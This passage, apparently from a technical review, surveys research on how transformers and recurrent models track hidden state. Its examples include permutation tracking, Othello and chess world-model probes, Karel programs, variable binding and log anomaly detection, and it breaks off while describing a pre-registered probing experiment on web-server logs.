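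### Toggles and the limits of learning

Parity is in TC0, and its circuit needs only a few layers. One threshold gate checks whether `flip` ran at least once, another whether it ran at least twice, and so on. The count is odd exactly when, for some odd $k$, it is at least $k$ but not at least $k+1$, which a few more layers of gates can check.

The TC0 limit therefore can't explain why a transformer fails on toggles. But attention isn't a threshold gate, and whether a transformer can track toggles in texts of unlimited length depends on how one idealises attention. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that self-attention cannot compute parity at arbitrary lengths if its output changes smoothly with its input and its activations stay bounded. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives an eight-layer solution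 for attention that averages over the highest-scoring tokens, with precision that grows with the text. The paper leaves open exactly which state-tracking problems ordinary attention can solve with that precision.

None of this matters for a session with a dozen toggles, which a few layers can count exactly. If a large model fails there, as happens with toggled locks in an experiment covered in a later section, it has failed to learn a solution that its architecture can express. The solution may be hard to learn because a tiny change in the input reverses the answer. For example, an attention head that averages over 100 commands gives 0.07 when seven of them are toggles and 0.08 when eight are, but the correct answers are opposite.

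### How trained transformers follow swaps

A transformer has a better method than one lookup per layer. The net effect of two swaps is itself a rearrangement, so a layer can combine neighbouring commands in pairs, the next layer can combine the pairs into fours, and so on. With $a_t$ for the permutation at position $t$ and $h_{t,l}$ for what the activations there hold after layer $l$, the rule is

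$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\cdot h_{t,\,l-1} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

In this method, called an *associative scan*, each layer doubles the number of commands covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations and ten for 1,000.

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that transformers learn something like the associative scan. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations. One version of the task permuted three items and the other permuted five. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on general text. They trained it further to give the current arrangement after every permutation, then compared its activations with those four algorithms would produce: simulating one step per layer, computing everything in a fixed number of layers, the associative scan, and a variant of the scan that computes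 parity first.

The variant uses the fact that every permutation is either odd or even, depending on whether it takes an odd or even number of swaps to make. In its early layers, a model can count the odd permutations and so rule out half of the possible arrangements. It then finds the right one by scanning over the remaining information.

Some trained models matched the plain scan and others the parity variant, and none showed signs of simulating the steps one at a time. In both kinds, the accuracy of a linear probe for the current arrangement rose roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if each layer doubles the span. A linear probe could read parity from early or middle layers in the parity models, but only from the final layer or not at all in the scan models. Only the parity models had attention heads that attended mostly to odd permutations.

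Li and colleagues patched activations between pairs of sequences that differed only in the first permutation. While the model read one sequence, they replaced its activations at a given layer, for every token up to a chosen point, with those from the other. In scan models, the stretch of early tokens they could replace without changing the prediction grew exponentially with layer depth. Parity models showed the same pattern when the two final arrangements had the same parity. When the parities differed, patching in a middle region moved the prediction only part of the way, to answers that were partly right but had the wrong parity.

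This is evidence that the models use the patched activations. It also shows that a probe for the current arrangement would fail early in the network, even in a model that goes on to answer correctly, because the activations there at the sixtieth permutation contain the combined effect of the last few permutations rather than the arrangement itself. Li and colleagues caution that the patterns are necessary signs of each algorithm but don't prove that a model runs exactly that algorithm.

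The scan models and the parity models were both nearly perfect up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy dropped steeply. The scan models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. In the parity models, parity stayed correct at lengths where the full arrangement was already wrong. In a separate test with three items, models trained on the first 25 permutations could extend to 50 if they had learned the scan but not if they had learned the parity variant. Pretrained Pythia models usually learned the scan, while those that started from random weights usually learned the parity variant. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, and sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which one a model learned.

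These models were given the correct arrangement after every step, but shell text shows the state only when a command prints it. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) used ordinary next-token training to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, on Python sessions of 64 commands. The commands rearrange five variables, and an occasional `print` shows part of the result. The model's accuracy fell rapidly as the gap between prints grew from one command to four, and it never learned the task when each command could rearrange all five variables at once. A transformer with enough layers for a scan may therefore still not learn one when the text seldom shows the result.

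### Models with a running memory

A classical recurrent network can easily apply each swap to its fixed-size memory as it comes, but it is slow to train because each update has to wait for the last. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba speed up training by making the update linear, $h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$, where $h_i$ is the memory and $x_i$ the input. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that S4 and Mamba thereby lose the advantage that recurrent networks have over transformers. S4 uses the same matrix $A$ at every step, and Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so their product is the same in any order. Both designs fall within TC0, like transformers.

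Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal tested models on three sets of 60 operations. These were the even permutations of five items, a set that is easier in theory but in which order still matters, and addition modulo 60. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that gave over 90% accuracy. One layer was enough at every length for a classical recurrent network and for a modified S4 whose matrix depends fully on the current input. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both sets in which order matters, even though the easier one is in TC0. The researchers leave open whether these designs can't express a fixed-depth solution for the easier set or just have trouble learning one.

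Newer designs keep the fast linear update and can still swap. DeltaNet and its successor Gated DeltaNet multiply the memory by $I - \beta kk^{\top}$, where the model computes the unit vector $k$ and the number $\beta$ from the current token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, work through the case $k = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$\beta=1:\ \tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad \beta=2:\ \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

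If the memory holds 1 and 2, the left matrix changes both to 1.5, so they can no longer be told apart, while the right matrix swaps them. The original designs kept $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Raising the limit to 2 lets the matrix have a negative eigenvalue, which a swap requires.

On the Python sessions, a DeltaNet with the higher limit learned the task in all five training runs and stayed accurate on sequences longer than those it was trained on. A transformer of the same size and a DeltaNet with the old limit both failed. Siems and colleagues found one head, in layer 12, that set $\beta$ close to 2 almost every time. Forcing $\beta$ below 1 in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head they tested in that layer had no effect. This is evidence that this small model uses the head's high $\beta$ values to produce its correct answers.

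A fixed-size memory can't hold everything a long terminal transcript has printed. In a test by Merrill, Li and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet that had to recall one bit from a list of 128 was right 68% of the time, while a transformer was almost always right. If a user swaps some file names and then prints a file, the model has to both follow the swaps and recall the contents. On a task of this form with up to 128 swaps, a hybrid with both kinds of layer was essentially perfect, but its accuracy fell to 57% when the old limit on $\beta$ was applied. Several released hybrids, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, use the old limit.

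It's less clear that this helps with real code. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 32.9 on a set of code benchmarks after the second stage of its training, while a closely matched transformer scored 32.1. Siems and colleagues suggest that one obstacle is events the text doesn't show, such as a script swapping two files only if some hidden condition holds. The model then has to track a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible system state, and a linear update can't do the division needed to revise it. Without that division, if each printed result rules out half of the remaining probability, the stored numbers shrink from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 until they round to zero.

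### Writing the state down

*A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) notes that the number of layers limits the longest chain of dependent steps a transformer can carry out in one pass, however long the text is. Written reasoning removes that limit because each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next token gets a fresh pass through all the layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this makes transformers strictly more powerful.

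If a model writes out which contents each of the five files holds after every swap, it needs only the previous line and one command to produce the next line. A transformer of fixed depth can learn this step, since there are only 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps. With one line of reasoning per swap, it can therefore follow a session of any length that fits in its context. The output of `ls` or `cat` can serve the same purpose because it puts part of the state back into the text, so an agent that often checks its files has less to work out in one pass.

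CWM is a transformer trained on records of Python runs that list the variables after every line. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) reports that CWM tracked five variables through 128 rearrangements with about 90% accuracy when the experimenter supplied each command. Without that help, it often miscopied the next command, as a later section discusses. The paper describes supplying only the commands, but its companion post says the correct state was also restored after each one. If so, errors could not build up, and the 90% figure measures accuracy on single steps rather than over a long chain.

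### How hard are real sessions?

On one view, the theorems describe a worst case that ordinary transcripts seldom contain. People rarely swap five file names a hundred times at a terminal without checking the result. Most commands that change a file overwrite it, move it once or delete it, and a scan with ten layers would cover even a thousand swaps. The difficulty also depends on how a task is worded. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal point out that a well-known test in which a story moves objects between boxes is not NC1-complete in its original form, although a version in which people trade objects is.

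Short Python functions in CruxEval, a benchmark of code understanding, provide some evidence against this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* measures the share of steps at which changing a variable could alter the final output. The median is 0.08 for its overwriting tasks and 0.75 for its swapping tasks, and the CruxEval functions cluster at both extremes. The paper concludes that natural code often needs the harder kind of tracking. That seems too strong, because nearly every step in a short function with no wasted lines affects the result, even if the function only applies one string operation after another. A shell session contains many unrelated commands, so it is probably closer to the overwriting tasks.

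The same paper tested current models on sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two GPT-6 models did well on overwriting. Their accuracy fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens on swaps and on updates whose new value depends on the old one, such as toggles. The paper doesn't report how much written reasoning the models used, so these results don't measure what a model can do in one pass.

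The smaller open models had to choose between five possible final states. Two with 7 billion parameters were right about 90% of the time on overwriting, and they did better when the text assigned "magic numbers" to words than when it put the same values into spreadsheet cells. On swaps they did no better than chance at any length, even on the shortest sequences, which had about ten assignments. The limits of TC0 can't explain failure on sequences that short, because combining assignments in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, covers sixteen assignments in four rounds.

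## Small models trained from scratch on moves and programs

A large language model is trained on so much text that nobody can trace where it learned to follow a renamed file, or tell whether its training data included a similar session. Small models trained from scratch avoid this problem because the experimenter writes the program that generates the training text and knows the hidden state behind every token. If the text never describes that state and the trained model represents it anyway, next-token training produced the representation.

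Most of these experiments use board games or toy programming languages, where, as in a shell session, each step can change a state that the text may not show. A list of Othello moves is like a transcript of only silent commands, because each move changes the board and the text never shows the result. But board games are an easier case. Every game starts from the same position, so there is no equivalent of the files already on a machine when a shell session begins. Every move must also be legal on the current board, so tracking the board helps predict every token, whereas most shell output doesn't depend on most files. Success in Othello shows that training on prediction can produce a representation of state when nearly every token depends on that state, which is a much stronger incentive than a shell transcript offers.

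### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each playable square was one token, and they gave the model no information about the rules or which squares are neighbours.

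On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The retrained model's error rate was only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%, against about 26% on the random network. But a non-linear probe can do some of the computing itself, so the researchers also tested whether changing the activations would change the model's predictions. They picked one square and adjusted the activations at the last move until the probe's output for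 that square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise pick up the original board again from earlier tokens. The model's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they used the labels "black", "white" and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so the same black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. A linear probe with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with at most 75% for one with the colour labels.

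The new labels also made the interventions simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The model averaged 2.72 mistakes per position without an intervention, 0.10 with this one, and 0.12 with the earlier method. This is evidence for the claim about use, because the model's legal-move predictions follow the edited board.

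The choice of probe labels could matter just as much for terminal text. If a model encodes whether a file is in the current directory, a linear probe for the file's full path might fail even though the model represents the file's location in another form.

How the model computes the board also bears on how it might handle commands. A square stays occupied once someone has played on it, so finding the empty squares only requires checking which moves appear in the text. After the first attention step, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Colours take several more layers because later moves can flip a disc repeatedly. At each token, the model works out the board from the whole list of moves. Nanda and colleagues point out that it can't apply the moves one after another, because that would take as many layers as there are moves.

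In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT seems to combine its internal board with shortcuts. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. This doesn't fit the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), that the model first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, because any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the internal board still changes the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model also uses the board.

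### Boards that can be read but aren't used

The finding that Othello models contain a decodable board is easy to reproduce. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and found similar board features in all of them. Models are less consistent in using the board to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer model that makes legal moves about 95% of the time and has a linearly readable board in its activations. Editing that board did not steer the model's moves, though editing the board in a four-layer model did. A single layer leaves little room to compute the board and then compute something else from it.

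In chess, the evidence that models use such representations is weaker still. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess models and had an adversary play legal moves against them, choosing each move to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The models with the largest training sets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. The adversary still forced an illegal move in 97% of its games against one of these models, which was trained on next-token prediction with ten million random games.

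A second adversary chose moves to make the board decoded by the probe as wrong as possible, which should have been an effective attack if the model used that board. It succeeded in 54% of games against the same model, while an opponent playing random legal moves succeeded in 67%. When the attack worked on next-token models with large training sets, the decoded board ruled out the illegal move more than 80% of the time, so in those cases the activations contained the information needed to avoid the mistake.

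The chess result seems to be the opposite of the Othello result, possibly because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, whose output is used only to predict the next token. A model may have finished using the board by then, so the representation found there could be left over from earlier layers. The successful Othello edits changed earlier layers too. The chess experiment is therefore good evidence that the last layer's board representation has little effect on the move, but weaker evidence that the same is true of earlier layers.

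*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested which Othello positions models treat as alike. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a small labelled sample, and checked whether the models gave the same label to games that end in the same position. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703, where 1 is perfect, and one with no Othello training scored 0.708. The trained models tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

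This is compatible with the 99.6% probe accuracy. Fine-tuning on a few examples shows which distinctions a model extends most readily to a new task, while a probe with millions of training examples can find distinctions that are present but less prominent. The grouping roughly fits the theory of prediction for a model that learns mostly from the next token. For a terminal, the same kind of grouping would put two file trees together when the next output would be the same, even if a later `cat` would print something different.

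### Two sets of rules in one model

Real shell text comes from systems with different rules. Array positions start at 0 in bash and at 1 in zsh, another common shell. The commands `a=(x y)` and `a[1]=z` print nothing, but they leave the array as `x z` in bash and `z y` in zsh. Until it is clear from the transcript which shell is running, a good predictor has to allow for both results.

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant with changed rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs in a line, so the same moves can produce different boards in the two games, and a long sequence of moves may not reveal which game is being played. The model represented both games' boards in largely the same way, so a probe direction fitted on one game could edit the model's representation of the board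 in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. By the last layer, the two games' representations of a square differed in proportion to how often its state differs between the games ($R^2 = 0.95$).

A small group of components in layers 4 and 5 controls which game's rules the model applies. Chawla and colleagues tested this on openings that fit both games, measuring how the model divided its probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves legal only in the variant. The ordinary Othello moves got 48%. Pushing these components in one direction raised their share to 68%, and pushing them in the other direction cut it to 1%.

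Another variant removes trapped discs from the board, and only about 19 in 20 million random games would still fit both its rules and Othello's after ten moves. On the rare longer sequences that do fit both, the probe for the variant's board was right on about 67% of squares, while the probe for the ordinary board was right on 99%. Tracking a second board would almost never have improved a prediction in training, and the model had largely stopped doing it.

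Earlier Othello work showed that a model can learn to represent the board when it always needs it. *MetaOthello* adds a controlled case in which the need for the board varies, and the representation varies with it. But the experiments used only one model size and equal mixtures of variants, whereas shell text contains different shells in unequal amounts. A model might treat a rarely used shell as it treated the second variant, even in sessions where that shell's rules matter.

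### Programs that steer a robot

Karel is a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around a grid. It resembles a shell more than a board game does, because the text contains instructions with fixed meanings and the state results from running them. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used a version with no loops or conditionals and only five instructions, which were move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

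Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five pairs of input and output grids, followed by a program of six to ten instructions that turns each input into its output. The examples did not include the intermediate grids. After training, the 350-million-parameter transformer wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

As the model wrote a program, Jin and Rinard ran the instructions written so far on each input grid and recorded the robot's state. They averaged the model's activations over its layers and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. A linear probe scored 63.2% on the three facts combined, and a probe with two hidden layers scored 82.3%. Over the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

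But the activations might contain only a list of the instructions, and the probe might be learning to run them. Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the instructions mean. They kept the model, its activations and the programs it had written, but worked out where the robot would go if, for example, "turn left" meant "turn right". They then trained a new probe to predict these new states. If the activations held only a list, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well. The new probe should do worse if they held the robot's state, because it would have to convert that state into the new one.

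| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every score fell, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents some of what the programs mean. The larger drops in the last column are hard to interpret because the reassigned meanings may make the probe's task harder, whatever the activations contain. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under those meanings, compared with two under the original ones, so the probe has more turns to add up. Swapping left and right avoids this problem because it roughly mirrors the robot's path. That swap lowered scores by 1.7 to 5.9 points, which is statistically significant but small relative to the scores.

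The prompt also complicates the comparison because it includes the output grids, which come from running the program with its original meanings. Even activations that stored only the prompt and the instructions would give the original probe some help. Jin and Rinard also tested the model with empty output grids, having it read a given program. This condition is the most like reading a shell transcript, since the model sees a starting state and a list of commands but no result. For the state one instruction back, the linear probe scored 60.5% with the original meanings and 59.8% with left and right swapped. A probe with two hidden layers scored 82.5% and 82.4%.

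The near-tie could mean that the model tracked little of the state once the outputs were removed, or that the probes could easily convert a path into its mirror image. The model had also not been trained on empty outputs. The gap for the linear probe did grow as the model improved, which Jin and Rinard take as a sign that the gap is real. Still, it is weak evidence that the model tracks the robot when it only reads instructions.

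The change in probe accuracy from one instruction to the next is better evidence against plain recall. Every training program had at least six instructions, so no output grid in the text showed the result of a shorter one. If the model only recalled grids, the probes should do badly on the first five instructions and then improve. Instead, the accuracy of a probe with two hidden layers for the robot's position fell steadily, from 93% after one instruction to 75% after five and 63% after eight, as one would expect if the model works through the instructions and its errors build up. A linear probe for direction did improve at the sixth instruction, from 51.5% to 59.9%, so some recall probably happens as well.

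The test that the researchers call an intervention changes the probe's labels but not the model, so it tests whether the state is decodable. Probe accuracy and program correctness rose together, which suggests that the model uses the state, but nobody edited the robot's position in the activations to see whether the next instruction changed.

A model's activations can also retain information that is no longer true of the machine. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026) trained a small model on programs for a simple virtual machine. One task computes two numbers and compares them, which erases both from the machine. A probe could still read the two numbers from the activations afterwards, with only slightly lower accuracy. Similarly, a probe might recover the contents of a deleted file from the activations of a model reading shell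 text, but this wouldn't show that the model treats the file as existing.

### Values that travel along a chain

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on programs with 16 assignments and a final question. A shortened example looks like this:

```
m = 4
r = 7
t = m
h = t
#h:
```

The answer is 4, because `h` takes its value from `t`, which takes it from `m`. The full programs had chains of up to four assignments, plus other chains that did not affect the answer. The trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time.

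If the model solved the task by keeping a table of variables, the table should be up to date at the end of each line. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes at every line break to read the values of all 26 possible variables. At the best layer, the probes recovered the complete state 8.90% of the time and the value of a single assigned variable 30.87% of the time. The first figure probably overstates how well the probes could read the complete state, because one line break in 16 comes right after the first assignment, when there is only one value to read. A probe that got only those line breaks right would score 6.25%.

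To find where the answer came from, the researchers then used patching with a copy of each program that had a different number at the start of the chain. Patching changed the answer at the right-hand sides of the assignments in the chain, mostly in layers 6 to 9, and then at the question itself. Patching individual attention heads showed that a few of them moved the number from one assignment to the next. Wu and colleagues describe this as "a dynamic process of information routing" and contrast it with a stored program state.

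The model also kept a shortcut from early in training, when it reached 56% accuracy largely by giving the number on the first line. That number was often correct because long chains tend to start there. The finished model still used this shortcut when the answer was on the first line. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, its accuracy fell sharply in those cases but was mostly unaffected when the answer was further down. A similar shortcut in a model of shell text could go unnoticed if the model were tested only on sessions with a familiar layout.

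### Carrying state and looking it up

A model *carries* a fact if its activations at later tokens still contain the fact, even when predicting the next token doesn't require it. A model *looks up* a fact if it retrieves it from earlier tokens when a prediction requires it. The Karel model appears to carry at least part of the robot's state, while the variable model mostly looks values up. Both models learned by next-token prediction, and the difference makes sense given what each had to predict.

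The Karel model needs the robot's current state at every token of the program, because the right next instruction depends on where the robot is. In the variable task, the token after a line break is the name of another variable, and the current values don't help predict it. Only one value matters, and only at the end, so copying the whole table forward would do little to improve the model's predictions, which is consistent with the earlier argument about recomputation.

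The two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable. Jin and Rinard used non-linear probes on activations from all layers to predict three coarse facts. Wu and colleagues used a linear probe at one token and one layer to predict the exact value of every variable. As the Othello work shows, linear probes can do badly when their labels don't match the model's encoding, so the variable model may hold more information at its line breaks than the 30.87% the probe recovered. The look-up account is convincing because of the patching results.

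At least for short chains, however, the variable model must have begun to work out a variable's value on the line that set it, rather than entirely on demand. Attention only runs backwards, so the activations on an assignment line can't depend on a later question. Yet patching those activations changed the answer, even on lines that contain no number. When the question came, the model retrieved the result. It stored each fact where the text established it, and no single token held the full inventory.

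That gives three possibilities for a shell. After `mv new.conf app.conf` in the nine-command session, `app.conf` contains port 443. For each possibility, the table shows where a good probe should find that number in a model that later predicts it correctly.

| How the model handles the port | At the prompt after line 6 | At `app.conf` in line 6 | At `port=` in line 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries it forward | yes | yes | yes |
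| Stores it at the command that set it | no | yes | yes |
| Works it out when asked | no | no | yes |

An experimenter who probes only at the prompt would conclude that the last two models have lost track of the file, although both print the right port. The patch at line 6 from the first section can distinguish them because it changes the predicted port only in the model that stored the number there. Another test is to block attention from line 9 to lines 3 and 6. Only a model that carries the port elsewhere could then answer.

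A single model may well do all three for different facts. In a transcript whose prompts don't show the working directory, almost every later file name depends on that directory, much as every Othello move depends on the board, so the directory is a good candidate for carrying. The contents of a configuration file may matter once in two hundred commands, so a model is more likely to look them up. The web-log experiment in the next section tests a prediction of this kind.

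The methods also fail differently. A model that keeps an inventory of files in its residual stream has limited room, so it has to leave out more information as the number of files grows. A model that looks values up returns an outdated one if the look-up stops a step short, for example because the model has run out of layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) finds that pretrained models asked about the contents of boxes work out what is in the relevant box at the end instead of building up a complete state as they read, and attributes several of their errors to this.

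## What models keep track of when they read logs

For years, researchers have trained models to predict logs, mostly to catch failures. A model that has learned what normally comes next can flag an unlikely event. These models seem a natural place to look for state tracking, because the same line can be harmless or alarming depending on the machine's state. In Ana's login log, "session opened" is fine once the lock has expired, but one minute earlier it would mean the lock had failed.

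### Predicting the next log event

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its system reduces each log line to its *log key*, the fixed text in the program's print statement. "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" becomes "Took * seconds to deallocate network", and a separate model checks the numbers. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, takes the ten most recent keys and gives a probability for every possible next key. The system raises an alarm if the next key is not among the nine most likely. It trains only on logs of normal operation, so it needs no labelled examples of failures.

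The main test used logs from HDFS, a storage system running on more than 200 rented Amazon machines. HDFS cuts files into blocks, and the log has one session for each of 575,061 blocks. Experts labelled 16,838 of these sessions, or 2.9%, as anomalous. After training on 4,855 normal sessions, DeepLog reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of anomalies caught).

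Du and colleagues chose an LSTM partly because it can keep state over long sequences, but their model receives only the previous ten lines, so it has no information about Ana's failures if they happened earlier than that. The alarm rule is also lenient. It accepts any of the model's top nine predictions, which is almost a third of the 29 different keys in the HDFS data, so a model could be quite wrong about the state without raising a false alarm. Du and colleagues also tried a simple table of how often each key follows each other key, which scored 0.94 using only the previous event.

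### Event counts do as well

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined six public datasets, including HDFS, and found that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events and that simple methods catch them. The paper's code repository, *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes a detector that counts how often each event type occurs in a session, ignores the order, and flags sessions whose counts are unlike any in the training data. A separate repository, *count vector clustering*, has another version of this detector that performs even better.

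The table compares these detectors with DeepLog on HDFS. All were trained on about 1% of the normal sessions. The figures for DeepLog and the one-event history come from Du and colleagues.

| Detector | Anomalies missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLog | 619 | 833 | 0.96 |
| One-event history | 739 | 1,360 | 0.94 |
| Pairs of neighbouring events | 3,303 | 1,311 | 0.85 |
| Session length | 10,606 | 56 | 0.54 |
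| Event types not seen in training | 10,773 | 95 | 0.53 |
| Event counts | 164 | 1,373 | 0.96 |
| Event counts, separate repository | 12 | 376 | 0.99 |

Counts work well because HDFS usually stores three copies of each block. *ContraLog* (2026), which proposes a newer detector, describes a typical normal session with three messages for machines receiving the block, six for confirmed transfers, and three for the new locations. If one copy fails, some count is no longer three. But the order of messages varies for harmless reasons. The three most common normal sequences differ only in where one event falls among the first four. The sessions contain 26,814 different sequences but only 666 different sets of counts.

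Some simple rules detect anomalies poorly. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) cite session length as a rule that does well on HDFS, but in the repository's results, session length alone catches only 37% of anomalies. In their own experiments on seven datasets, the best method varied so much that they recommend no single method for all of them.

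In supercomputer logs, a single line is often enough to reveal an anomaly. On BGL, the log of a Blue Gene/L machine, a rule in Landauer and colleagues' repository reaches an F1 of 0.993 by flagging any event type missing from a random 1% of the normal lines. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) found that 99.9% of the anomalies in another supercomputer log, Thunderbird, share one message template. The same study classified over 91% of BGL's anomalies as contextual, meaning that their surroundings are unusual too, but a detector that can recognise the message doesn't need the surroundings.

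A more direct test is to remove order information from a model that could have used it. Wu, Li and Khomh (2024), in *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?*, trained a transformer on labelled log sessions with and without information about each event's position. Removing this information, which left the model with an unordered collection of events, lowered F1 from 0.996 to 0.995 on HDFS and from 0.994 to 0.993 on BGL. ContraLog, which does receive messages in order, was more sensitive in its developers' tests to deleting or duplicating a message than to moving one, although moving certain messages by a single place raised the alarm score sharply.

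High scores may also reflect repetition in the data. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, found that with a random split, 99.95% of HDFS test sessions had exactly the same event counts as some training session. When they kept all sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, the average precision of an LSTM trained on labelled sessions fell from 0.999 to 0.627. Average precision measures how well a model ranks anomalies above normal sessions. For a linear classifier that saw only the counts, it fell from 0.991 to 0.867. The results varied a lot from split to split, so it is uncertain which model does better. A model that had learned how a block moves from creation to deletion should cope better with new combinations of familiar events, and there is little sign that the LSTM had learned this.

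Many log models receive input that leaves out the relevant state. *LogNEO* (2026) uses GPT-Neo, a transformer language model, but gives it only the event types. Its developers inspected a sample of missed anomalies and found that about 70% were abnormal values, such as a wrong number of blocks, which preprocessing had removed from the text.

The benchmarks don't test whether log models track state, so a high score is weak evidence either way. An order-blind method can still represent state. Until Ana logs in, for example, the hidden state is the number of failures, and the order of other events around them doesn't matter. The count-based detectors in the table get this number from a program that counts for them. Finding out whether a predictor keeps such a count itself requires looking at its activations.

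### A prediction made in advance

In May 2026 an experimenter trained small transformers, with 0.27 to 13 million parameters, on seven kinds of data, including web-server logs, Othello games, Bach's music and flight records. The experiment tested a strict rule that the residual stream contains a fact if and only if predicting the next token requires it. For web-server logs and mazes, the experimenter committed numerical predictions about what the models would contain to a public code repository before training them. This practice, called *pre-registration*, prevents a researcher from adjusting a hypothesis afterwards to fit the result.

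In the first test, the model read mazes on an eight-by-eight grid and predicted the path to a goal one step at a time. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, so the rule implied that the activations should no longer encode the starting cell late in the path. The experimenter predicted that a probe for the starting cell would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15, so the prediction was wrong.

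To explain this, the experimenter proposed *carry-through*, in which attention copies tokens from distinctive positions, such as the start of a sequence, into later activations whether or not they are useful there. Under this weaker rule, a model could contain a useless fact that appears as a token in a distinctive position, but should not contain one that it would have to compute from several tokens.

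The experimenter tested both halves of the new rule on NASA web server logs from July and August 1995, grouped into sessions of requests. One feature was the size class of the first response in a session, which carry-through should preserve. The other was the number of large responses so far. No token contains that number, so the model would have to keep count, and the experimenter predicted a gap of no more than 0.10 for this feature.

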